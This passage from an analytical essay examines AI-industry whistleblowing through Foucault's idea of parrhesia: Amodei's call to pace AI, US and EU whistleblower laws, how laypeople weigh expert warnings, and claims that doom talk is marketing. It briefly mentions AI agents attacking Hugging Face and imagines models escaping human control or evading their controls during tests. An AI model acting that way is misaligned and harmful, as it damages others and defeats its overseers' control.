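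Competitors are closer to being Amodei's equals, and they were unlikely to be angry. Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, and admitted that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Sam Altman, whose company's agents had carried out the attack, had already said in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). After the essay appeared, Altman agreed to let in outside evaluators as well, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Competitors could have hurt Anthropic by racing ahead if it slowed down alone, but Amodei did not propose that.

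Investors had more reason to object. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that the essay conflicts with the planned sale of shares. A chief executive who tells buyers that his product ought to improve more slowly may lower the price they will pay. But Amodei also reassured investors by writing that progress would still seem fast and that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice commercial advantage. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took the essay for marketing. If Amodei expected investors to like it, he was in no danger from them, but outsiders can only guess what he expected.

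In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead to do what it thought right. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this is sometimes true but says that at other times the company has not done the right thing or has had no choice. Even if Amodei is entirely correct, these losses came from business decisions and would have happened even if he had written nothing, so they cannot show that it was dangerous for him to speak.

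Of Amodei's listeners, the government best fits the role of one who could punish him. Wiblin describes a number of people in the Trump administration as extremely hostile to Anthropic and apparently out to get it. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei comes closest here to the adviser at a king's court, because he was telling a stronger party something it did not want to hear, at some risk to his company. But he offered little criticism. In the essay he asked the government for help and did not accuse it of doing anything wrong.

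Amodei's frankness is also open to question. Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law on AI, which Wiblin attacked after it leaked. Under the draft, the federal government could stop a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court in Washington that danger was imminent, and the order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin conceded that Anthropic had good reason not to give a hostile administration wide powers over the company. Amodei said Anthropic could have handled the matter better and attributed the trouble to communication. His November essay set out principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself.

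Wanting a slower pace is consistent with distrusting the officials who would enforce it. But if Amodei thinks this administration would abuse the power to stop a training run, a parrhesiast in his position would tell it so directly. His September essay doesn't include that criticism, which would probably be the most dangerous thing he could publish.

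## Whether legal protection removes the risk that parrhesia needs

Whistleblower laws are meant to let people speak without fear of punishment. For parrhesia, this seems to produce a paradox:

1. Parrhesia requires the speaker to be in danger.
2. A law against retaliation removes the danger.
3. So nobody who has the protection of such a law can use parrhesia.

If legal protection removes the risk that parrhesia needs, a parliament that protected frank speakers to encourage them would end parrhesia, and a tyrant would do more for it than a democracy could.

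### How much danger a law can remove

Foucault thought parrhesia required danger, but the risk of ending a relationship was enough, and a law can hardly prevent that. A court that orders a company to take an engineer back cannot make his colleagues trust him or ask him to lunch. The paradox would arise only if a law removed this danger as well.

A law against retaliation also does not prevent all retaliation. It mostly gives the victim a right to sue. A company can still dismiss an employee illegally, and he then has to show why it dismissed him, probably while looking for another job. Guido Strack won his first court cases three years after the EU retired him.

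Still, a law protects a speaker better than the promise Pentheus gave the herdsman, because an employee with a legal right can appeal to a court stronger than his employer. He usually needs some courage, though less than the herdsman did.

The argument is right about some cases. If an employee reports a faulty safety test through a working channel, to managers who thank him for it, he is doing technical work and not using parrhesia. That would be a success for the law, since the managers find out about the test without anyone having to be brave.

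### Can a company organise courage?

Companies also have their own rules for raising concerns. Vandekerckhove and Langenberg (2012), in *Can we organize courage?*, ask why employees often stay silent when these rules allow them to speak, and why managers often ignore those who do speak. They answer that the listener needs courage too. In a company with several layers of management, each person who hears a warning must repeat it to someone more powerful. They call this a parrhesiastic chain, and it breaks at the first person who is unwilling to take the risk. Alex Turner's proposal at Google DeepMind seems to have got no further than senior policy staff.

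One of their examples comes from a communication technology firm in London. An employee told the finance director that the chief executive was sexually harassing her, and he sent her to the firm's only human resources manager. Lawyers and senior staff doubted the employee's credibility. The manager knew that the usual solution was to pay the complainant to leave, and she thought the firm would probably dismiss her too if she objected. But the chief executive had made crude sexual remarks to her as well, so she told the lawyers about them and said she would take the matter further. The chief executive had to leave, and the manager kept her job.

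Their other company, a steel company, had for more than two decades rewarded employees for speaking openly, in what it called a "rule free space". In 2007 Langenberg interviewed eight people there, and most told her that criticism was part of the company's culture. One complained that the divisions did not share information freely and that this delayed production. The board liked her other findings but dismissed this complaint almost at once, and it wanted to know who had made it. She refused to say. The employee had evidently preferred telling a visiting researcher to using the free space. However, a single incident cannot show that the policy had failed, and the board may have wanted to ask the employee for details.

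Vandekerckhove and Langenberg conclude that organising courage takes "the courage to disorganize". A procedure prepares a company for the complaints it expects, while parrhesia is unexpected and leaves people unsure what to do. After the crisis, the London firm began writing new procedures, which might eventually make it as deaf to criticism as the steel company's board.

They go further and place the truth of parrhesia in the act of speaking, which they describe as "me saying this". Even if every factual claim in a criticism is wrong, someone has still taken the risk of making it. They therefore object to procedures that examine the speaker's motives or the accuracy of the report separately. Their view seems wrong for safety warnings, where accuracy matters most. It also fits their London example badly, since the human resources manager believed the complaint because she had heard similar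 remarks herself.

Callers need little courage to use an anonymous hotline, but someone still has to pass the message on. Vandekerckhove and Langenberg point out that operators sort calls into categories, and they doubt that anyone goes back to read those filed under "other". A call from an AI employee who thinks a lawful project is reckless might well end up in that category.

*Speaking Truth through Power* (2020), a Copenhagen Business School study of internal hotlines in Denmark, treats the hotline as a management technique meant to "contain, codify, constrain, standardize, and neutralize" criticism. It uses Foucault's idea of a dispositive, roughly the combination of rules, institutions and ideas through which power works, to explain why hotlines take different forms and create dilemmas for the organisations that run them. The study relies on descriptions of how hotlines are used, which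 can show what becomes of a complaint but not how many callers would have kept silent without a hotline. Standardising complaints can also help the people who make them, because forty reports of the same fault are harder for a board to ignore than one angry email.

### Facts that need no hero

Someone who wants to prevent a disaster can reply that it doesn't matter whether the person reporting the danger is a parrhesiast. If a dam is cracked, the people living below it need to know, and a timid clerk who reports the crack through a safe channel helps them as much as a brave one who warns people publicly. Senator Chris Coons gave a similar reason for a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, saying in a statement from his office (2025) that he had long worried that technology companies know much more about the harms of their products than regulators and the public do.

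The reply seems right, and it also shows the problem with relying on heroes. If speaking is dangerous, the public mainly hears from people who can bear the risk. An engineer whose right to live in the United States depends on his employer may know just as much as a colleague with savings and American citizenship, but he has more to lose.

Protecting disclosures also does not require judging whether someone is a hero. Vandekerckhove and Langenberg compared guidelines for whistleblowing policies and found that Transparency International requires only an honest belief that the information is true, whatever the motive. Under that standard, an employee who reports a real danger out of spite would deserve protection, although he fails Foucault's condition of duty.

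### What the laws protect in December 2026

The main texts differ most in whether they protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a similar colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | A lawsuit, court orders during the case, legal fees | In force |
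| New York's RAISE Act | No section heading mentions employees | None listed | None listed | None listed | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or an authority, and the public under certain conditions | A ban on retaliation, interim relief, and a burden of proof on the employer | In force through national laws |
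| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, poor responses to a substantial and specific danger, and security weaknesses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a superior or colleague able to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Bill, still pending on 5 November 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government,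 so an employee who objected to a lawful military use of AI, as Turner and Sofia Liguori did, could not rely on this part of the act.

California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 gives employees more breaches to report, because it forbids AI developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires the largest ones to follow their own published safety plans. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, notes that the law now protects employees who report such false statements, but only when they report them to the authorities or inside the company. It adds that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. A lawsuit by the employee would probably worry a large company more.

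The act also partly addresses the hotline problem. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel, send the person who used it monthly updates, and share the reports and its responses with directors and senior officers every quarter. The company need not show a report to a director or officer whom it accuses. A hotline operator therefore can't simply leave a warning under "other". But LawAI thinks companies could often work out who sent a report, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid them to try.

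New York's AI law adds little, if any, protection for employees. The sections listed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* include transparency, reporting and violations, but none has a heading on whistleblowers. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* mentions employee protections, but these match none of the official headings. New York's general whistleblower law matters more. According to LawAI, it covers contractors as well as employees, and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger even if nobody has broken a law and only one person would be seriously harmed.

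The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive sets minimum standards that each member country must put into its own law, and the AI Act applies them to people who report breaches of the Act. Coventry University's *AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a tool that the EU opened in November 2025 for reporting possible breaches to the regulator anonymously. An employee can also be protected if he goes to the press, provided that he has already reported the breach to the authorities without result or reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent. In either case he has to be revealing a breach. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so he may be able to argue that a reckless training run is a breach.

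The federal bill would fill a large gap in American law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal protections for private employees generally cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and AI safety warnings seldom fit them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* gives the example of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which may protect employees of publicly traded AI companies, but only if they report matters such as securities fraud.

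Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), an employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If he had no final decision after 180 days, he could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. He could not sign these rights away in a contract. The bill also forbids blacklisting, which matters to people who have already left. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

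California's protections could also shrink, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws they consider onerous. In June 2026, two House members released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which, according to MeriTalk, would override some state AI laws but includes its own whistleblower protections.

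### An engineer who calls a journalist

An engineer in San Francisco helps train AI models. He believes that his company's next training run, which is lawful, will produce a system that can escape human control. He tells his manager, then writes to the state attorney general, and finally calls a journalist. The company dismisses him.

SB 53 applies only if his employer has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies that had publicly passed this threshold, OpenAI and xAI. Models have grown since then, so more companies have probably passed it by now.

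His job also matters, because SB 53 protects reports of lawful danger only from employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could include anyone with a part in information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and that the courts may have to decide. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* considers the definition quite narrow. An engineer whose only task is to make training faster may well fall outside it. He would then have no protection under SB 53, even when he speaks to his manager, and the older California law would not help him because he isn't reporting a breach of the law.

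If he does qualify, he still needs reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial. A general forecast that AI will kill everyone by 2030 would probably not be enough. He would have a much better case if an earlier model had evaded its controls during tests and the company planned to train a stronger one with the same controls.

With that evidence, SB 53 protects his conversation with his manager and his letter to the attorney general. He could also write to a "federal authority", but SB 53 does not define the term, and LawAI warns that it may not include members of Congress. The protection does not extend to his call to the journalist, because SB 53 does not expressly protect disclosures to the public, even if the danger is imminent.

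His earlier reports may still help him in court. If he shows that they contributed to his dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. His call to the journalist is an obvious reason for the company to cite, especially if he revealed confidential information. In that case, it could also sue him for breaking his confidentiality agreement. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent the reports it protects, but it doesn't protect calls to journalists.

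The federal bill would make him safer up to the same point. It would cover him whether or not he worked on safety, and he could write to any member of Congress. However, he would have to reasonably believe that the company had failed to respond appropriately to the danger, and the bill does not mention the press. New York's general law covers reports to superiors and public bodies, so it would not protect the call either.

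The call is the part of his conduct that most resembles what departing researchers have done. None of these American texts would have protected Jacob Coxon's public posts, for example. The paradox therefore hardly arises for public warnings about dangers that break no law, because the law leaves most of the speaker's risk in place.

### Wider protection and the case for secrecy

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the federal bill but want to widen it. They would remove the requirement that the employer has failed to respond appropriately. Under that requirement, an employee would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. LawAI is more satisfied with the bill and thinks its most important feature is its coverage of dangers that break no law. Gitau and colleagues'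 criticism still seems right, because an employee may know exactly what is wrong with a model without knowing what the directors have decided to do about it.

Some of the other changes affect who can risk speaking. The bill covers a company's own contractors, but may not cover researchers at independent organisations that test the company's models without pay. California Legislature records show that lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's protections before it passed. Gitau and colleagues would also treat it as retaliation if a company withdrew visa support from an employee because of his report, and would explicitly count shares as part of back pay. Engineers at Anthropic receive a median of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity, according to self-reported figures. Courts have not settled whether an employee can recover shares that had not yet vested.

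Gitau and colleagues' boldest proposal would protect disclosures to the public. An employee could go to the press if official reports had brought no adequate action within a reasonable time. Employees could also do so if they reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or that using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The rule would not cover classified information. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that this protection would be new in the United States. They present it as an alternative to heavier regulation, arguing that companies could have more freedom to innovate if their employees were free to raise the alarm.

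Employers can reply that some secrets protect the public as well as company profits. To explain why a training run is dangerous, an engineer may have to describe how it works, which could help a competitor or a hostile government repeat it. He might reveal a security weakness before anyone has fixed it. He might also be wrong, and a journalist usually has no way to test the model. An official can check his report privately, before publication makes the information impossible to take back.

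California's legislature accepted much of this reasoning. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they publish. It also exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law, because they might contain information that threatens public safety.

The case for secrecy is strong for technical details but weak for opinions. If the engineer tells a journalist only that he thinks the next training run is reckless, he gives nobody a way to steal or copy the model. He may damage the company's reputation, but so can any public criticism.

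Another problem with sending the engineer to officials is that he could make a protected report to someone who has no power to stop the run. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. If the remedy is a new law, voters and legislators need to know that people inside the company are worried.

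The proposal to protect public disclosure whenever official channels seem futile would need careful limits, since an employee who distrusts his company may easily believe they are futile. A narrower rule could protect him when he publicly gives his opinion of a danger, but leave confidential evidence to official channels unless the danger is imminent. The 2024 open letter asked the companies for something close to this. The engineer could still lose friends, or a promotion he could never prove he would have received, so his call could still be parrhesia.

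## Authority from courage and authority from certified expertise

A journalist who hears a warning from an AI engineer has to decide how far to believe him. The risk to his job is a reason to think he is honest, and his years of training AI models are a reason to think he knows what he is talking about. She would like him to be both honest and competent, since he could be sincere but mistaken, or well informed but lying.

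### Socrates and the generals

At Berkeley, Foucault used Plato's *Laches* to illustrate trust based on a speaker's life. The dialogue begins as a search for an expert. Two Athenian fathers, Lysimachus and Melesias, want a good education for their sons. They watch a man named Stesilaus demonstrate fighting in heavy armour, cannot tell whether the skill is worth learning, and ask two well-known generals, Nicias and Laches. Nicias thinks the lessons would be good military training, but Laches objects that the Spartans, the best soldiers in Greece, never use such teachers, and that Stesilaus has won nothing in battle.

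Both generals then turn to Socrates, who is younger than they are, is not yet eminent, and has no special competence in military training. Nicias tells the fathers that whatever subject a conversation with Socrates starts on, he always leads the other person into explaining their own way of life. Foucault compares Socrates to a touchstone, the black stone on which the Greeks rubbed gold to see whether it was genuine. Socrates tests whether a person's life agrees with the reasons they give for it.

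Laches explains why he would accept such questioning. He loves to hear a man discuss virtue if the man's deeds match his words. He calls this agreement a Dorian harmony, after the musical mode that Plato associated with courage. When the deeds don't match, the better the man speaks, the more Laches hates listening. Laches has never heard Socrates argue, but he commanded at the battle of Delium and saw how bravely Socrates behaved there. Foucault concluded that harmony between words and deeds, rather than birth, citizenship or intellectual competence, identifies the parrhesiast.

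Socrates' life gives him the right to ask the generals what courage is, but neither general can define it, and at the end he admits that he can't either. The fathers never get an agreed verdict on the fighting lessons. If they had wanted only that, they would have done better to follow up Laches's point about the Spartans, which concerned results in battle.

A researcher who leaves a company he thinks reckless is living by his words, which gives him some standing to ask former colleagues why they stay. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* credits Jacob Coxon with the moral rigour to stop building AI, and calls it nihilism that people like Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, continue. Hubinger could answer that he works on making AI safe, so he may be living by his words too. Either way, staying does not make his estimate less likely to be correct.

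### Flatterers, friends and strangers

Laches had seen Socrates in battle, but most people have to judge a frank speaker on less evidence. Two later Greek writers whom Foucault discussed tried to explain how to do it.

In his essay on telling a flatterer from a friend, Plutarch thought that self-love makes each of us his own greatest flatterer, so everyone needs a frank friend, but a skilful flatterer can pass for one. Foucault took two tests from the essay. A true friend behaves as he talks, as Socrates did. He also keeps the same tastes and opinions in any company, whereas a flatterer changes his to suit whoever he is with.

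A listener can test a public figure's steadiness by comparing what he tells different audiences. Coxon accused executives of failing this test when he wrote that they sound calm in the press and frightened in private. But people can also be steady because they ignore evidence. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that he used to think AI more capable than people was decades away, but no longer thought so. Plutarch might have counted this against him, though scientists ought to change their views when the evidence changes. For forecasts, it matters whether someone's opinion changes with the evidence or with his audience.

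The physician Galen, writing about a century after Plutarch, preferred a stranger to a friend as an adviser, because a stranger neither loves nor hates the person he advises. He advised his reader to look for a man known for flattering nobody, who does not visit the powerful or dine with the rich, and to ask him privately to point out the reader's faults. In Foucault's account, the adviser should also be old enough, and at least as rich as the person he advises, since a poor man has an interest in flattering a rich one. The reader should then question him, and be suspicious if he is too kind. The Cynics would have found the advice about money ridiculous, because they thought nobody attached to wealth could be wise.

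Galen's adviser is trustworthy because he is safe, which is nearly the opposite of Foucault's condition that the speaker be in danger. Hinton was financially secure and had little to fear from Google, so he is a weak example of parrhesia but close to Galen's adviser. A young engineer who has just lost his shares fits Galen's description poorly. A journalist could reasonably trust both men, the engineer because his loss suggests that he means what he says, and Hinton because his security suggests that nobody is paying for his opinion.

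Galen was a doctor, but he did not require the person who tells a man his faults to be one. Anyone who spends enough time with a man can see that he is vain or bad-tempered. But being observant and fair-minded is not enough to tell whether an AI system will escape human control, so a listener also needs some way to judge the speaker's knowledge.

### How a layman chooses between experts

The fathers in the *Laches* had what the American philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the novice/two-expert problem. He asks whether someone who remains a layman can have good reason to believe one of two disagreeing experts. An expert, for him, is a person with a substantial body of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. Having a reputation for expertise is a separate matter. He lists five kinds of evidence a layman might use:

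- the arguments that each expert gives;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- how other experts rate their competence, including through degrees and professional posts;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

A layman usually cannot judge an expert's technical premises, but he can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman accepts this as indirect evidence that the first expert knows more. He is wary of fluency, because a well-coached witness may speak fluently without knowing the subject.

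He treats a credential as a form of agreement, since examiners pass candidates who have learned the methods and facts that the examiners themselves accept. Credentials help a layman less when equally certified people disagree. In Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Hinton recently said there is a "significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind, and his interviewer asked why anyone wouldn't listen to a man who has devoted his life to understanding how AI works. One reason is that Yann LeCun, who has done the same, disagrees with him. In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport assures readers "as a computer scientist" that companies can build very useful products on this technology without any fear of moving towards catastrophe. His training certifies him on how the systems work, but it is much less clear that any degree, his or Hinton's, certifies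 a person to forecast what they will do to society.

Goldman thinks track records may be a layman's best evidence of expertise. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An expert whose predictions of this kind are repeatedly right must know something that laymen do not.

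Some AI forecasts will soon be as easy to check. According to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027. If that doesn't happen, there will be reason to trust the project's later forecasts less. But nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction, so a listener has to assume that skill at forecasting what AI can do carries over to forecasting catastrophe.

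People also apply this test carelessly. Alex Turner told NDTV that being famous doesn't make someone a good forecaster, citing Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher who in 2015 compared worrying about killer AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The remark has aged badly, but a single remark doesn't establish a track record, and Ng could still be right that AI will not kill anyone on purpose.

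### Why numbers of experts can mislead

Goldman shows that more believers do not always provide more evidence, so counting experts can mislead, even though it seems easier than judging them. He imagines a guru whose followers accept whatever he says. If a thousand followers agree with the guru, an outsider has no more reason to believe him than before.

The general argument uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Let H be the claim, and suppose that an expert, X, believes it. The listener multiplies his odds on H by a likelihood ratio, which is how likely X would be to believe H if it were true, divided by how likely X would be to believe it if it were false. If he then learns that Y believes H as well, he multiplies by a further ratio:

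P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, this ratio is 1 and Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right. This is true even if Y sometimes disagrees with X, as when he agrees 80% of the time in both cases. His agreement does count if he had some chance of catching X's mistake, for instance because he ran his own experiment or looked hard for flaws in X's reasoning.

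David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general, and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. He agrees with Goldman that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about laymen, and proposes giving up the problem as Goldman framed it. Even if Coady is right about the proof, it seems sensible to ask where each expert got his opinion before counting him.

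### What an insider can claim

An AI researcher who resigns with a warning often has authority from both courage and certified expertise, and also knows facts that outsiders don't. Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares, trained models at two leading companies, and heard what senior people say in private. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reminds sceptical readers that the companies' staff work with models the public has never used.

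Goldman compares expert testimony with eyewitness testimony, and the comparison fits a researcher's access to a model. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether the witness was there and how good his eyesight is. Similarly, a journalist can check whether a researcher worked on the model he describes, without understanding how the model works.

| | Where it comes from | What it supports | How a listener can check it | How it fails |
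|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courage | What the speaker risks or gives up, and how he lives | That he believes what he says | Find out what speaking really cost him, and compare his words with his conduct | Brave people can be wrong, and a sacrifice can be smaller than it looks |
| Certified expertise | Training, posts, published work and the judgement of qualified peers | That he is competent on questions in his field | Look at his arguments, interests and past forecasts, and at who agrees with him independently | He may speak outside his field, or the whole field may share a bias |
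| Access | Having been present | That certain things happened | Ask other witnesses, or look for documents and outside tests | He may have seen only part of it, be out of date, or be unable to show what he saw |

Access goes out of date fastest. Hinton left Google more than three years ago, so when he talks about the newest models he relies on his scientific knowledge and what others tell him. Coxon's knowledge of Anthropic was current in September 2026, but he had worked there for only four months.

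A warning that rests on all three is stronger than a warning that rests on one, provided that each supports the right part of it. Listeners go wrong when they treat one as a substitute for another. They may accept Coxon's forecast because Coxon was brave, or accept an engineer's opinion of his chief executive's motives because the engineer is good at mathematics.

### The argument from sacrifice

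Suppose a researcher gives up a large sum to say publicly that AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years. Many people find this persuasive, and their reasoning seems to be that she gave up money to say it, so she believes it, so it is probably true. An example with invented numbers shows how strong each of these inferences is.

The first question is whether she believes what she is saying. A suspicious listener starts with a 30% chance that she does. He thinks perhaps one believer in 20 would make this sacrifice, and one non-believer in 500, which makes a believer 25 times as likely to do it. Odds of 30 to 70 become 750 to 70, so he should now be about 91% sure that she believes it. This inference is strong if the loss was real, she knew about it beforehand, and she couldn't have got the same attention while losing less. The ratio should be lower for someone like Coxon, who kept his OpenAI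 shares and could expect to find work.

Now suppose the listener is certain she believes the catastrophe is coming. Before he heard of her, he gave it a 10% chance. He thinks someone in her position is twice as likely to believe this if it is true as if it is false. Odds of 10 to 90 therefore become 20 to 90, or about 18%. If he also allows for the 9% chance that she is insincere, he ends up at about 17%. He has good reason to take her more seriously, but he should still think she is probably wrong.

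A ratio of 2 can be reasonable even for an expert. A future catastrophe cannot cause her present belief, so her belief is evidence only if she has noticed something now that makes the catastrophe more likely, and has understood it correctly. She may also have come to the belief through colleagues, books or an anxious temperament, which could have led her to it even if no catastrophe were coming.

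The size of the sacrifice hardly affects this second step. If she had given up ten times as much and the first ratio were 250, the listener could be 99% sure that she was sincere, but he would still put the chance of catastrophe at only 18%. Someone about to give up millions has a strong reason to check her argument first, which might raise the second ratio a little, but once she has given them up, she has an equally strong reason not to find a mistake in it.

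The second step is much stronger for some other claims. Suppose she says that her company skipped a safety test she was meant to run. She would be very unlikely to believe this if it were false, so the ratio might be 50, which would raise a 10% chance to about 85%. The difference comes from her access, since her courage is the same in both cases.

The arithmetic also applies to reassurance. If an Anthropic researcher lost her job for publicly calling her colleagues' fears baseless, we should be fairly sure she meant it, but only slightly less worried about AI.

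### Thousands of employees

A listener does not meet this researcher at random. He hears about her because she resigned, out of thousands of people who could have.

Suppose the companies employ 5,000 researchers in total, another invented number, and that one in ten of those convinced a catastrophe is coming resigns in public. If no catastrophe is coming and 1% are convinced, there will be about five resignations. If a catastrophe is coming and 2% are convinced, there will be about ten. At least one resignation is more than 99% likely in either case, so a listener learns almost nothing about the danger from the news that somebody has resigned in protest. He could learn more from the total if he knew how many resignations to expect from a harmless technology, but nobody knows that. Newspapers also don't report on employees who think the danger is small and keep working.

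A survey is better in this respect because it includes people who would never resign. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question mentioned losing control of AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first and can't be more likely, so the respondents probably did not have firm estimates. The survey still shows that the worry is common among researchers who have not given up anything for it.

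Shared sources of belief weaken the count further. Coxon, Hubinger and Samuel Marks worked at the same company, discussed the same incidents and had probably read many of the same essays. Axios describes people in the AI companies spending their nights and weekends with similar enthusiasts, talking about how AI could cure cancer or destroy humanity. If a shared argument contains an error, few people in such a group are likely to notice it. This matters less for Coxon's report that his colleagues are frightened, because each of them knows whether they are frightened. Hubinger's agreement was therefore good evidence for that report but much weaker evidence for the forecast.

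### Do warnings advertise the product?

Critics have long suspected that when AI companies call their technology dangerous, they are also calling it powerful. In April 2026, Olson called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. Emily Bender, a linguist who wrote the disputed Google paper with Timnit Gebru, told the BBC that the warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and that they draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reproduces her remarks.

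Coxon's resignation brought more such criticism. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Marx (2026) writes in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI impress investors, and considers the companies' environmental impact the greater threat. Serazio (2026) makes a milder claim in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, that a warning can also be a sales pitch, which allows that the person giving it may be sincere.

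Others suspect a political aim. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares the AI companies with the American cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks that AI companies instead protect themselves by flooding the debate with possible future risks. Critics in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) argue that public fear will lead to rules so expensive that only the largest companies can afford to comply. Parker Thayer, a researcher whom Ough quotes, found that accounts of people who fear extinction had spread Coxon's posts in the first few minutes. He pointed out that these people belong to the same funding networks as the AI companies, and that two of the main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, have invested in Anthropic.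 Elon Musk replied to Thayer that someone had long been preparing this "psy op", though within days he publicly agreed with Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace.

These suspicions are hard to reconcile. Thayer thought the campaign was meant to regulate AI "into oblivion", but that would ruin Moskovitz's and Tallinn's investment. A company that wanted customers to see its product as powerful would also take a risk by telling governments that the product might kill everyone. Different critics could be right about different executives, but the same warning can hardly serve all these purposes.

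Investors' reactions support part of the charge. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), an analyst at the rating agency S&P answers "No" when asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence says that the danger, if anything, helps the companies, since businesses and governments will have to spend money on AI to defend themselves against it. He adds that a company wants such attention before it sells shares. The investor Paul Kedrosky reports that others fear the attention could hurt the company, because the White House might respond by taking a stake in it.

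Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and rose 17% above their offer price, The Business Times reports. The rise shows that the warnings did not scare investors away, but it does not show that they attracted any, because we can't know how the shares would have done without them. Kedrosky suggested another motive to Channel 4 News, that people were buying because it felt like a last chance to make money before something worse happened. NDTV notes that 94 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus consisted of warnings, including one about the threat to humanity's existence. These warnings are weak evidence of either marketing or courage, since a company selling shares has to disclose its risks and investors can sue if it doesn't.

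In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander argues against the critics that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a later survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics by his account, in which over half put at least a 10% chance on extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He adds that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and dates Amodei's first discussions of the risk to 2013. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly reports that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or marketing, although Hinton and others had given similar figures for years.

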